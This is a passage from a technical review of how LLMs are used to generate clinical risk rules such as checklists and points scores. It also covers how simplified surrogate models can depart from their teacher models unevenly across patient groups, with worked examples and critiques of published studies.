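In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction* (September 2026), Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues did give LLMs some data to work from. They used a public data set of 303 patients and held back a fifth for testing. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each received one prompt, with context from the training data, and wrote a short rule list. The researchers told the models not to use outside medical knowledge or statistical optimisation. They then turned the answers into code without first testing or correcting them.

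The GPT-4o rules classified 70.5% of the test patients correctly and the Claude rules 80.3%. An ordinary decision tree reached 86.9% and a random forest 90.2%. With about 61 test patients, the gap between the Claude rules and the tree is four patients. The scores also imply that the test set contained 33 positive patients for the LLM rules but only 29 for the other models, so the researchers may not have tested them all on the same patients.

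The printed rules have problems that a simple check would have caught. The first rule in the GPT-4o list predicts disease for patients who meet three conditions, including a maximum heart rate above 150. The second rule also predicts disease for everyone who meets the other two conditions, so the first rule never changes an answer.

More seriously, both lists treat ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise, as a sign that the patient does not have heart disease. The GPT-4o list does the same with chest pain brought on by exercise. Doctors normally read both as warning signs. The most likely explanation is that the data's labels were reversed, with 1 meaning healthy. If so, the 13 cases that the GPT-4o rules appeared to miss were healthy people, and the 5 apparent false alarms were sick patients the rules missed.

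Alaswad and colleagues write that the rules match medical intuition, but add that they did not formally assess clinical validity. The study is therefore weak evidence about how accurate LLM-written rules are. It does show that readable rules offer no protection unless someone with the right knowledge reads them closely.

### How AgentScore builds a checklist

AgentScore, built by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, uses the LLM only to suggest checklist items, which ordinary code then tests. The LLM in the main experiments was GPT-5.

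A fixed grammar limits the suggestions to eight kinds of rule. Most of the examples below come from checklists that the system produced.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Blood urea nitrogen of 30 or more |
| Range | Creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Category | Emergency or urgent admission |
| Yes or no | On a ventilator |
| Ratio or difference | Heart rate divided by mean blood pressure is 1.5 or more |
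| Count | At least two of several abnormal findings |
| Short "and" or "or" combination | White cell count of 10 or more and bicarbonate of 25 or less |
| Trend or rank | Lung function at least 15% below the patient's best in five years |

The grammar still allows far too many rules to test. For a task with 50 variables, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues estimate 7.6 trillion rules, which would take about 24,000 years to test at a tenth of a second each. The LLM's medical knowledge narrows the search to rules that a clinician might consider.

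The LLM suggests one to three rules per round, for up to 100 rounds. It receives variable names and types, summary figures such as quantiles and the share of missing values, and rule scores, but never a patient's record. This reduces the exposure of private data, though the researchers caution that summary figures can still leak information.

Code then calculates each rule's AUROC and discards rules that score below 0.60. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of sensitivity (the share of positive cases that meet the rule) and specificity (the share of negative cases that don't). For example, if 50% of patients who die and 20% of those who survive meet a rule, it scores (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65 and passes.

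This filter discards rare danger signs unless they are combined with others. Suppose 5% of patients who die have a certain finding, compared with 0.1% of survivors. The finding is 50 times as common among those who die, but its AUROC is only (0.05 + 0.999) / 2 = 0.52, so the code discards it. Specificity can't exceed 1, so a rule can't reach an AUROC of 0.60 unless at least a fifth of the positive cases meet it. A rarer sign can get onto the checklist only if the LLM combines it with others in one rule.

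Another filter removes near-duplicate rules. To measure the overlap between two rules, the code looks at the patients who had the outcome and divides the number who meet both rules by the number who meet at least one. The paper gives the overlap limit as 0.9 in one place and 0.95 in another, and makes an exception for a rule that adds enough new information.

A separate LLM call then judges whether each surviving rule makes clinical sense. It can reject a rule but cannot change one or add its own. Another call chooses up to six accepted rules for a checklist, then revises the selection over several rounds using the code's measurements of how well each version predicts. The system keeps the version that performs best on validation patients.

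Finally, the code sets the number of points that counts as high risk. By default, it selects the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Suppose a threshold of two points gives 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and a threshold of three gives 60% and 85%. J is 0.40 for two points and 0.45 for three, so the code selects three, even though that threshold misses twice as many positive cases. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues note that developers can use another criterion, such as one that weights each kind of error by how harmful it is. A hospital more worried about missed emergencies than false alarms should use a different criterion.

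Building one checklist takes at most about 220 LLM calls, which the researchers estimate would cost $1.12. The table gives the full cystic fibrosis checklist, which predicts death within three years. A score of two or more points means high risk.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15% from the patient's best in five years | 1 |
| FEV₁ is 50% of the predicted value or less | 1 |
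| FEV₁ is 30% of the predicted value or less | 1 |
| Intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home | 1 |

Every patient who meets the third item also meets the second, but the overlap filter allows both if enough of the patients who died had readings between 30% and 50%. A patient at 45% needs another point, from a recent decline or long antibiotic treatment, to count as high risk.

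### How well the checklists predict

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested AgentScore on eight tasks from two large collections of US hospital records. The tasks included predicting deaths, long stays and the need for drugs that raise blood pressure. The table shows the average AUROC across the eight tasks.

| Method | Form | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Up to four levels | 0.73 |
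| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | Points score with varied weights | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | Checklist of up to six items | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | Short points score | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | Short points score | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | Checklist of up to six items | 0.62 |

All the other methods learned directly from patients' outcomes, without an LLM. AgentScore's checklists performed almost as well as the decision trees and are simpler to apply. The checklists' AUROC ranged from 0.81 for deaths among patients with atrial fibrillation to 0.59 for long stays among patients with lung cancer. A hospital that can accept a four-level tree would do slightly better on average by using one instead of the checklists, and wouldn't need the LLM.

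AgentScore's lead over FasterRisk depends partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. FasterRisk can give items different weights, but they restricted it to six items and to weights of −1, 0 and +1 so that its scores would resemble checklists. The result shows that AgentScore is better at building very simple scores, but FasterRisk might have done better with its usual range of weights.

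The kidney-injury task was also easier than it sounds. The task was to determine whether a patient was diagnosed with acute kidney injury during the stay, and the methods could use measurements taken up to ten days after admission. Doctors make this diagnosis largely from a rise in creatinine, and AgentScore's checklist includes a high creatinine level, so it may be detecting some injuries that have already happened. The other methods had the same advantage, so this affects the score of 0.79 more than the comparison between methods.

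The researchers built a checklist to predict intensive care deaths using one hospital's patients and tested it on another's. It scored 0.738, higher than two established severity scores, SOFA and SAPS-I. Optimal Checklists scored 0.759, so the LLM was not needed to beat the older scores.

AgentScore built its cystic fibrosis checklist on the UK's patient registry and tested it on Canada's, which has 7,582 patients. On the Canadian data, Optimal Checklists had an AUROC of 0.454, which is worse than guessing. AgentScore reached 0.601 and did better than a guideline for lung-transplant referral and an FEV₁ cut-off of 30%. But 0.601 is low, and barely above the 0.60 that AgentScore requires of each item when building a checklist. The outcome occurred in 4.9% of the UK cases and 32.0% of the Canadian ones, which suggests that the two data sets defined it differently.

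A checklist with a good average score can also contain an odd rule. AgentScore's checklist for deaths among patients with heart failure gives a point for a creatinine level between 1.5 and 5.0, and three points mean high risk. A patient with an emergency admission, a blood urea nitrogen of 40 and a creatinine of 4.9 has three points and counts as high risk, assuming no other results earn points. If the creatinine rises to 5.1, which normally means worse kidney function, the patient drops to two points and no longer counts as high risk. The data may explain the upper limit, for example if many patients above it were on long-term dialysis. A clinician should find out before using the checklist, because the LLM's plausibility check did not reject the rule.

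The 18 clinicians who said they would usually rather deploy AgentScore's checklists than FasterRisk's scores also found the checklists closer to the reasoning in guidelines in 85% of comparisons and easier to use at the bedside in 71%. These answers, too, assume that the two are equally accurate. The clinicians also commented on FasterRisk weights such as +3 and +5, which the accuracy tests did not allow, so the scores they judged seem to differ from the ones in those tests.

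Their trust depended heavily on validation. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average trust in an AI-generated score was 2.7, rising to 4.4 if the score had passed external validation on 50,000 patients. Both of AgentScore's external tests included fewer than 8,000 patients.

AgentScore does not ensure that a checklist works equally well for different groups of people. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that the rules may reflect past biases in care or record-keeping. They call for a fairness audit and subgroup tests before any deployment, and describe their checklists as research products that are not for clinical use.

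### Revising rules in response to errors

Xu and colleagues' method, Medical Heuristic Learning, gives the LLM more freedom. The program it writes and edits can be either a tree or a points score. Most of the experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max as the LLM.

The LLM writes the first version of the program from two tables. One contains statistics from the training patients, such as each variable's average and how strongly it is associated with the outcome. The other contains medical expectations that the LLM itself wrote, with a suggested threshold for each variable.

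The software runs that version on the training patients and sends the LLM a random sample of those it got wrong. From the second version on, it also sends a sample of patients whom the previous version classified correctly but the new one doesn't, to show the LLM what its last edit broke. The LLM then makes a small change to a threshold, weight or condition. The software keeps every version that runs properly, even if it is worse than the one before, then picks the one that does best on separate validation patients. Unlike AgentScore, this method sends the LLM individual patients' data, which a hospital would have to account for in its privacy arrangements.

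In one run with 3,000 patients from a critical care database, the first version of the program correctly identified about 95% of positive cases but only about 15% of negative ones. Later edits corrected much of the imbalance. Over three runs of this size, the final programs correctly identified an average of 78.5% of positive cases and 62.5% of negative ones.

The method compared best with other methods when data were very scarce. With only 10 training patients from the critical care database, its programs classified 64.1% of test patients correctly, compared with 58.2% for the best of ten other methods. With 50 patients, three of the other methods did better, one of them only slightly. With 1,000, XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, reached 76.9% and the LLM's programs 70.8%.

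On the other main task, predicting depression from blood chemistry, the LLM's programs showed little sign of an advantage even with 10 patients. They classified 53.3% of patients correctly, little better than chance, while logistic regression classified 55.5% correctly. Xu and colleagues emphasise the programs' F1 score of 0.623, the highest among the methods that didn't give every patient the same answer, but flagging everyone would score 0.667 because half of the test patients were positive.

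The researchers also trained the methods on data in which one outcome was much rarer than the other. On the depression task, with 1,000 training patients and 50 negative cases for every positive one, XGBoost found 1 of the 1,500 positive cases in the test data. The LLM's programs found 565 but also wrongly flagged 377 of the 1,500 negative cases.

This comparison favors the LLM, because the researchers left the other methods at a fixed 50% cut-off and did not give the rare cases extra weight. Lowering the cut-off, a routine fix, would have made XGBoost flag more patients. The LLM's programs also weren't reliable at these ratios. When Xu and colleagues tripled the training data for the same task, the programs became strongly biased towards flagging patients.

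The programs would not have been useful as an alarm for a rare condition either. Among 5,100 patients with the same ratio of positive to negative cases as the training data (1 to 50), they would find about 38 of the 100 positive cases and raise about 1,257 false alarms, so only 3% of the alarms would be real.

The choice of LLM affected the kind of error more than the overall score. Xu and colleagues compared seven configurations, and the best and worst F1 scores on each task differed by only 0.028. On the depression task, GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 score, 0.664, because its programs flagged nearly everyone. They correctly identified 89.9% of positive cases but only 19.2% of negative ones. Programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.7-Max were more balanced. A hospital that chose an LLM by its F1 score could end up with a rule that flags almost every patient.

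Because the rules are ordinary code, developers can also revise them when a hospital changes what it records. Xu and colleagues simulated a change from one set of sepsis measurements to another, with only 40 new patients to learn from. Editing the old program produced a more cautious one than writing a new program did, with higher sensitivity (89.1% vs. 81.2%) but lower specificity (28.7% vs. 37.0%). Both programs were about 59% accurate.

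### Which safeguards made the difference

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues removed parts of AgentScore one at a time and remeasured the average AUROC. Testing each rule on patient data and letting the LLM respond to the results made the largest difference.

| Version of AgentScore | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.71 |
| Without the push for different kinds of rule | 0.70 |
| Without the overlap filter | 0.69 |
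| Without revision of the checklist | 0.69 |
| LLM alone, without data tests or feedback | 0.59 |

The model's own ability mattered less. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o or with DeepSeek V3.2, average performance fell only slightly. They did not test the system with only the plausibility check removed, so the check's contribution is unknown.

Good candidate rules were not enough either. When a simple procedure built the checklist by adding the same accepted rules one at a time, the average fell to 0.53, close to guessing. FasterRisk, choosing from those rules, reached 0.69. A careful search over combinations of rules therefore matters, but an algorithm like FasterRisk can do it instead of an LLM.

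Xu and colleagues varied the information the LLM had at the start. All four versions in the table also received feedback on their errors. The figures are the percentages of critical care patients the final programs classified correctly.

| Information at the start | 10 training patients | 1,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neither table | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Medical expectations only | 58.3% | 59.4% |
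| Patient statistics only | 57.1% | 70.7% |
| Both | 64.1% | 70.8% |

With 1,000 patients, the statistics accounted for almost all of the improvement. Feedback on errors did not make up for leaving them out, perhaps because a sample of mistakes shows the LLM which patients the program got wrong but not how common each pattern is. With 10 patients, neither table helped much alone, but the two together did. The LLM's medical knowledge therefore seems most useful when a hospital has too few records to learn from, but such a hospital also has too few records to test the result properly.

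The easiest safeguard is to tell the LLM exactly which variables the hospital records. In the Alfred Health study, GPT-4 produced only one usable rule set in ten attempts when given the prompt with the bank-fraud example, and that rule set agreed with the clinicians' rules on 17.5% of reports. After the researchers listed the hospital's variables and their scales, GPT-4's average agreement with the same style of prompt was 45.5%.

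None of these safeguards specifically protects patients with rare emergencies or groups for whom the rules work badly. AgentScore's item filter and default threshold can both suppress rare alarms, and a program can do well on the F1 scores Xu and colleagues use by flagging almost everyone. A hospital would have to set a minimum sensitivity for urgent cases before the LLM starts work, and check the finished rules against it for each group of patients.

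## For which people does a surrogate depart from its teacher?

A surrogate that matches its teacher on most patients can still match it poorly for one sex, one ethnic group or people with an unusual combination of conditions. In the main audit of this problem, small trees fitted to conventional models matched some groups almost equally well, but in the worst case one group's fidelity was 11.5 percentage points below average. The worst-matched group was often not the smallest, so a hospital can't identify the affected patients by group size and has to measure fidelity in each group.

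### Measuring a fidelity gap

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues proposed two measures in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022). F is the surrogate's fidelity on all patients, Fⱼ is its fidelity in group j, and G is the number of groups.

Maximum gap from average = the largest value of F − Fⱼ across the groups

Mean gap between groups = 2 / (G(G − 1)) × the sum of |Fⱼ − Fₖ| over all pairs of groups

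The second measure averages the difference in fidelity over all G(G − 1)/2 pairs of groups. Suppose fidelity is 95% among 600 patients in group A, 90% among 300 in group B and 80% among 100 in group C. Overall fidelity is 92%. Group C is furthest from this, so the maximum gap from average is 12 points. The pairs differ by 5, 10 and 15 points, so the mean gap between groups is 10 points.

The measures differ more when the worst-matched group is large, because the average is then closer to that group's fidelity. If two-thirds of patients are men, and a surrogate matches its teacher on 80% of men and 95% of women, overall fidelity is 85%. Fidelity for men is then 5 points below the average but 15 points below fidelity for women.

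### How a gap changes who gets flagged

A model's parity gap is the difference between the share of patients it flags in one group and the share it flags in another. A patient's residual is the surrogate's output minus the teacher's. For yes-or-no verdicts, the residual is −1 if only the teacher flags the patient, +1 if only the surrogate does, and 0 if they agree. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate changes the teacher's parity gap by exactly the difference between the two groups' mean residuals.

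Surrogate's parity gap − teacher's parity gap = mean residual in group 1 − mean residual in group 0

Each surrogate output equals the teacher's output plus the residual, so the share of a group that the surrogate flags equals the share the teacher flags plus the group's mean residual. Subtracting one group's share from the other's proves the result.

Suppose a teacher flags 20% of each group, while its surrogate flags 20% of group A and 14% of group B. The mean residuals are 0 for A and −0.06 for B, so the surrogate introduces a six-point gap between the groups' flag rates.

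However, residuals can cancel out, so the group that loses flags may have the higher fidelity. The table shows one way the example could arise, with 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's alarms | 200 | 200 |
| Alarms the surrogate loses | 60 | 60 |
| Extra flags it adds | 60 | 0 |
| Surrogate's flags | 200 | 140 |
| Fidelity | 88% | 94% |

The surrogate loses 30% of the teacher's alarms in both groups, but group A looks worse off on fidelity alone and group B looks worse off on the share flagged alone. A hospital therefore needs the counts of lost alarms and extra flags for each group, not just the gap between groups on one measure.

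*Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same decomposition to set an upper limit on a student model's parity gap, based on the teacher's gap and the student's average departure from the teacher in each group. The limit can be loose. For example, if a surrogate's flag rate is six percentage points lower than the teacher's in both groups, the limit allows the gap to grow by 12 points, although the gap does not change.

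A change in the parity gap can also be an improvement, for example if the teacher was flagging one group too often. Either way, a committee can't judge whether a teacher is fair by reading its surrogate, even if nobody built the surrogate to mislead.

### The 2022 audit

Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity gaps on four data sets. The models predicted high income (48,842 people), passing the bar exam (20,427 law students), death in intensive care (21,139 records) or reoffending (6,150 defendants). They compared men with women in the income and intensive-care data, two racial groups in the reoffending data and five in the law-school data. No model received the attribute being compared as an input.

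Each data set had two teachers, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) and a small neural network. The researchers tried four explanation methods on each teacher. The sparse decision tree and the generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, are single simple models that could replace the teacher. LIME and SHAP produce a new weighted sum to explain each prediction, so they still need the teacher for every case.

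The table gives the results for the trees. The researchers calculated AUROC against the teacher's verdicts, so it measures how well the tree ranks people the teacher flagged above people it didn't. Agreement, which the paper calls accuracy, is the share of matching verdicts. Both gaps are means between groups, in percentage points.

| Data set | Teacher | Tree's AUROC against the teacher | AUROC gap | Agreement gap |
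|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic regression | 96.1% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Income | Neural network | 95.9% | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Law school | Logistic regression | 98.3% | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Law school | Neural network | 91.1% | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | Logistic regression | 84.6% | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Intensive care | Neural network | 73.4% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 98.6% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
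| Reoffending | Neural network | 98.9% | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The audit's headline figures, from LIME explanations of the neural networks for income and law school, are much larger. In the law-school data, LIME's agreement with the teacher was 21.4 points below average for the worst-matched racial group. In the income data, agreement differed by 20.6 points between the sexes. In the intensive-care and reoffending data, the gap in agreement between groups was at most 2.4 points for any method. The reoffending data had only six variables, which may be why a small tree could match the teacher so closely.

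SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, because it then reproduces the teacher's output exactly. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs.

The paper reports most of the gaps as statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers tested whether the gaps were above zero, and a mean gap between groups can't be negative, so even differences due to chance would tend to pass the test. The size of a gap is more informative than its statistical significance.

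The appendix lists the worst-matched group for each combination of data set, teacher and single-model surrogate. The worst-matched group was the largest in 7 of the 16 combinations, the smallest in 6 and a middle-sized one in 3. It was always the less common sex in the intensive-care data and usually the larger racial group in the reoffending data.

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) looked for similar gaps in explanations that list a model's most important inputs. One of their tests makes small random changes to the inputs an explanation leaves out. If the prediction changes a lot, the explanation has missed something the model uses. On credit, school-performance and reoffending data, the size of this change differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons, 7 of which involved neural networks. Across all their measures of explanation quality,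 18.5% of 162 comparisons showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The study supports checking each group, but it doesn't show how large the gaps would be for a tree, because these explanations are not rules that could replace a model.

### The intensive-care tree with two very different gaps

For the intensive-care tree fitted to the logistic regression, agreement with the teacher differed by only 1.2 points between the sexes, but AUROC differed by 8.1 points. The teacher predicted survival for 96% of patients, so agreement depends very little on how the tree handles the 4% predicted to die. AUROC gives those patients much more weight because it compares each of them with patients predicted to survive.

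The paper's figures imply that the tree's AUROC was about 81% for the worse-matched sex and 89% for the other. The teacher's results were fairly even across the sexes. The shares it flagged differed by 1.4 points, and its AUROC against real deaths differed by 3.6 points, less than half the gap the tree introduced.

A gap of 1.2 points in agreement can accompany a much larger gap in the share of the teacher's flags that the tree reproduces. Suppose the teacher flags 40 of 1,000 men and 40 of 1,000 women. The tree misses 10 of the flagged men and 22 of the flagged women, and adds no flags of its own. It agrees with the teacher on 99.0% of men and 97.8% of women, but reproduces 75% of the flags for men and only 45% of those for women.

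The paper's margin of ±0.8 understates the uncertainty in the 8.1-point gap. That margin comes from five repeats, which seem to have used the same test patients, since the teacher's scores didn't vary. The teacher flagged roughly 85 of about 2,100 test patients. With so few flagged, the sampling error of the difference is around five points by a standard formula, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The result is a good reason to count lost alarms separately for each sex, but it is weak evidence that trees generally work worse for one sex in intensive care.

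### Why small trees lose rare, high-risk combinations

A small tree has to put people who would get different answers from the teacher into the same leaf and give them all one answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, describe this as averaging people within a cell. People whose true scores are far above their cell's average lose the most.

Fever in a patient with sickle cell disease is a medical emergency, although most people with a fever are not in danger. Sickle cell disease is much more common in people of African descent, so a surrogate that omitted this combination would affect them far more than other groups.

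Suppose an emergency department has records for 10,000 patients. Of these, 2,000 have a fever, 200 have sickle cell disease and 40 have both. The teacher flags all 40 and 5% of everyone else, 538 patients in total. A tree algorithm looks for the single question that best separates flagged patients from the rest. Asking about sickle cell disease lowers Gini impurity by only 0.0014, because most patients with the disease have no fever and the teacher flags few of them. If the teacher flags 12% of the 2,000 patients over 75, asking about age lowers impurity by 0.0022. The algorithm therefore chooses age, even though the combination of sickle cell disease and fever identifies 40 patients whom the teacher always flags.

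The tree might reach the combination later, but it may hit its limit on forks first. A minimum leaf size can also prevent the tree from isolating these 40 patients. Santana and colleagues used a 5% minimum in their heart-failure trees, which would be 500 patients here. If the 40 end up in a leaf of 1,000 and the teacher flags all of them plus 5% of the others, it flags 8.8% of the leaf, so the tree labels all 1,000 patients "not urgent".

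Losing these 40 alarms lowers overall fidelity by only 0.4 points. But if all 40 patients are Black, these errors alone lower fidelity among the hospital's 1,500 Black patients by 2.7 points, and the tree misses 40 of the teacher's 113 alarms for that group, or 35%.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a general result about selecting people by score, as in college admissions. Suppose one group has a smaller share of high scorers, but group membership makes no difference to anyone's true score. Then for any simple rule that averages together people with different true scores, there is a more complex rule that selects people with higher true scores and also selects more people from the disadvantaged group.

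This doesn't transfer directly to triage, because when a high score means urgent need, the group with fewer high scorers may just be healthier. The proof also doesn't show how large the improvement would be or whether a hospital could find the better rule. The averaging still happens in any small tree, whichever group has more urgent cases.

The paper also shows that adding group membership to a simple rule makes the rule more accurate, even when membership is irrelevant to the true scores, because it helps to predict the details that the rule left out. But the new rule ranks members of the disadvantaged group below otherwise identical people. A hospital that tries to fix a tree by adding a question about ethnicity could therefore improve the tree's average performance while treating some patients worse.

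### Evidence from compressed networks

Research on pruning, which shrinks a neural network by removing some of its weights, has found a similar pattern. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed 90% of the weights from networks that classify photographs. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but for 637 of the 1,000 types of object, the change differed significantly from the overall change. The losses were concentrated in a few types.

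The pruned and original networks usually gave different answers on about 10% of the test images. Many of these images were difficult for the original networks too. Human reviewers found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of a sample of these images, compared with 9% of other images. Some of what a smaller model loses is therefore noise, and a hospital would need clinicians to review the disagreements before deciding how much they matter.

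*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examined networks that detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The share of non-blond men whom the network misclassified as blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women.

Those are relative increases from low starting points. The rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to about 4.4% for women. The network also missed more blond people, with a larger increase for women (from 19% to about 27%) than for men (from 63% to about 68%). Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The study is good evidence that compression affects groups differently, but which group it affects more depends on the kind of error.

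The 2020 paper also proposes an audit that doesn't require knowing anyone's group. Developers have experts review the cases where the original and compressed models disagree. A hospital could do the same with a teacher and its surrogate, which might reveal problems in groups that the hospital's records don't identify.

### What causes the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues found that the gaps for LIME and SHAP grew when the explanations used fewer inputs. For trees, using fewer inputs had varied effects but sometimes widened the gap. This matters for bedside rules, which have to be short.

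An unfair teacher was another possible cause, so the researchers retrained two of the neural networks to flag the groups at more similar rates, then fitted new trees. In intensive care, the agreement gap fell from 2.0 to 1.6 points, but the AUROC gap rose from 3.0 to 4.1. In the law-school data, the agreement gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the training data for the original law-school network included extra copies of students who failed the exam, and the fairer network's did not. Without those copies, the original gap was 3.9 points, so a better comparison is 3.9 to 0.8. The fairer network was also much worse at predicting who would pass, with an AUROC of 62% instead of 83%.

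Even when a model isn't given a person's sex or race, these can often be inferred from its other inputs. The researchers trained new teachers and surrogates on only ten intensive-care inputs that revealed almost nothing about sex. The agreement gaps shrank to 0.6 points or less. One tree still had an AUROC gap of 6.6 points, because the new teachers flagged only about 3% of patients and the tree again ranked the flagged patients of one sex less well.

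*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used simulated data to test causes one at a time. It studied LIME, with neural networks and logistic regressions as teachers. The table gives the largest gap in agreement between the groups for each cause.

| Cause | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| One group makes up little of the training data | 1.6% |
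| The teacher lacks an input that affects the outcome | 1.6% |
| The training data cover only part of one group's normal range | 4.5% |
| The same input has a different meaning in each group | 27.6% |

The last cause has a medical parallel. The same creatinine reading usually indicates worse kidney function in a woman than in a man of the same age, so a single threshold doesn't suit both equally well. In the simulation, the gap was 27.6% when the neural network wasn't given each person's group, and 5.9% when it was.

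On real income data, however, adding each person's sex to the network's inputs slightly increased the gap. The simulations therefore identify causes worth checking, but a hospital can't use them to predict whether adding an input will help. They also suggest that a group's small size matters less than whether its patients' records mean the same thing as other patients' records.

### Remedies, including one that backfired

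The simplest remedy is to give each group equal weight when fitting the tree. Balagopalan and colleagues did this by duplicating records from smaller groups until every group was the same size. This did not shrink the gaps much in most data sets, and it made the 8.1-point gap in the intensive-care tree considerably larger. They don't explain why, but the sexes were already fairly similar in number, and duplicating records doesn't add new kinds of patient.

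Balancing the teacher's training data also had mixed results. It reduced the same intensive-care gap from 8.1 to 5.8 points, but increased the AUROC gap for the tree distilled from the law-school neural network from 5.8 to 10.8.

For LIME, the researchers tried Just Train Twice, which fits a simple model, finds the cases it gets wrong, and fits a new model that gives those cases more weight. With neural networks as teachers, this reduced the gaps on three of the four data sets, but not on the reoffending data. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some settings. The method doesn't require data on anyone's group, so developers could try it with trees, though the researchers did not.

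Reducing the gap is not always a good goal, because a surrogate that matches its teacher for 90% of one group and 80% of another could close the gap by getting worse for the first group. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest instead choosing the surrogate with the highest fidelity in its worst-matched group. For alarm rules, a hospital could compare the share of the teacher's alarms that each rule keeps in the group where it keeps the smallest share.

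### What a gap does to decisions

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who sees a teacher's prediction and an explanation of it. They assumed that when the prediction is right, the officer decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% with a poor one. When the prediction is wrong, they assumed the officer decides correctly 65.0% of the time with a good explanation and 68% with a poor one, because a good explanation makes the officer slightly more likely to accept the prediction. The good-explanation figures come from an experiment in which people judged beer reviews, and the researchers chose the poor-explanation figures as plausible values.

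As they widened the fidelity gap from 0 to 15 points in the simulation, the officer's decisions became less accurate for one sex than for the other. They estimate that the gap could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants a year. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed figures. It probably understates the risk when a surrogate replaces its teacher, because a poor explanation only occasionally changes the simulated officer's decision, while a tree that decides alone changes the decision every time it disagrees with its teacher.

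### Tests with newer models

Recent studies show that distillation does not always widen gaps between groups. The closest medical test is *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), which distilled large pretrained models for tabular data into much smaller models. It compared their fairness on eight health data sets, using the parity gap and the difference in error rates between groups.

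When the student was a set of boosted trees, both gaps shrank slightly on average, by 1.3 and 1.4 points. With a small neural network, the parity gap shrank by 3.4 points but the error gap grew by 4.1. A hospital that checked only how many people each model flagged would have considered the neural network fairer.

These results are encouraging but may not apply to a one-page rule. The boosted-tree students could use up to 300 trees, each with up to six levels of questions, so they had far more room for rare combinations than a one-page rule does. Tanna and colleagues also measured each student's fairness against real outcomes, not how often it matched the teacher in each group. They advise hospitals to test the student and teacher they plan to use, because the averages may not hold elsewhere.

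In speech recognition, gaps between demographic groups also usually narrowed after distillation, while overall accuracy fell. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compares distilled speech models with their teachers. The gaps narrowed in 21 of 27 comparisons and widened in 4, but the distilled models made more errors overall in all 27, by up to 31% in relative terms.

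The way developers distil a model can also affect fairness. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi, 2024) found that distilling image classifiers significantly changed accuracy for up to 41% of classes, even when every class had the same number of examples. Training on softer probabilities, which reveal more about the teacher's second choices, made the students fairer, sometimes more so than their teachers. This is another reason to fit a surrogate to probabilities instead of verdicts, although the study didn't include small trees.

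Fidelity may also fall when patients differ from those in the development data. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that students mostly matched their teachers on familiar kinds of data but often diverged from them on unfamiliar kinds. Students could also amplify any bias left in a teacher after debiasing training. A hospital with a different patient population should therefore repeat the group comparisons on its own records.

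None of these studies fits a small tree to an LLM's verdicts and compares the tree's fidelity across patient groups. The closest evidence about LLMs comes from their use as explainers. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five LLMs explain conventional models' unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. They ran each case with the person's protected attributes (such as sex or race) stated, left out or swapped for another group's.

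Some LLMs made plausible but false statements more often for certain groups, because the input values that triggered these errors were more common in those groups. Using a more faithful LLM removed this difference. When the input stated a person's group, the LLMs also gave some historically disadvantaged groups less explanation or described their cases more negatively. Leaving the group out of the input mostly solved this.

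An LLM teacher might judge the same symptoms differently when the notes mention the patient's ethnicity. A tree without that input can't copy the difference, so it would have lower fidelity but might be fairer. If the LLM uses the patient's sex for a sound medical reason, a tree without that input loses useful information. Developers could distinguish these cases by giving the LLM each record with the attribute stated, left out and swapped, and asking clinicians to review the cases where its verdict changes.

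Developers would also need enough alarms in each group. The earlier estimate of 9,000 test records would rise to about 90,000 for a group that makes up 10% of patients, unless they sampled that group directly.

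## What happens when the patient's record is incomplete?

A rule needs a value for every input it uses, but patients' records often lack some of these values. Many systems treat an unrecorded finding as normal. In its main test, this shortcut put about one patient in twelve in too low a risk category. Software can avoid most of these errors by checking whether a missing value could change the result and asking for it only if so, but someone must be available to answer.

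### How notes become inputs

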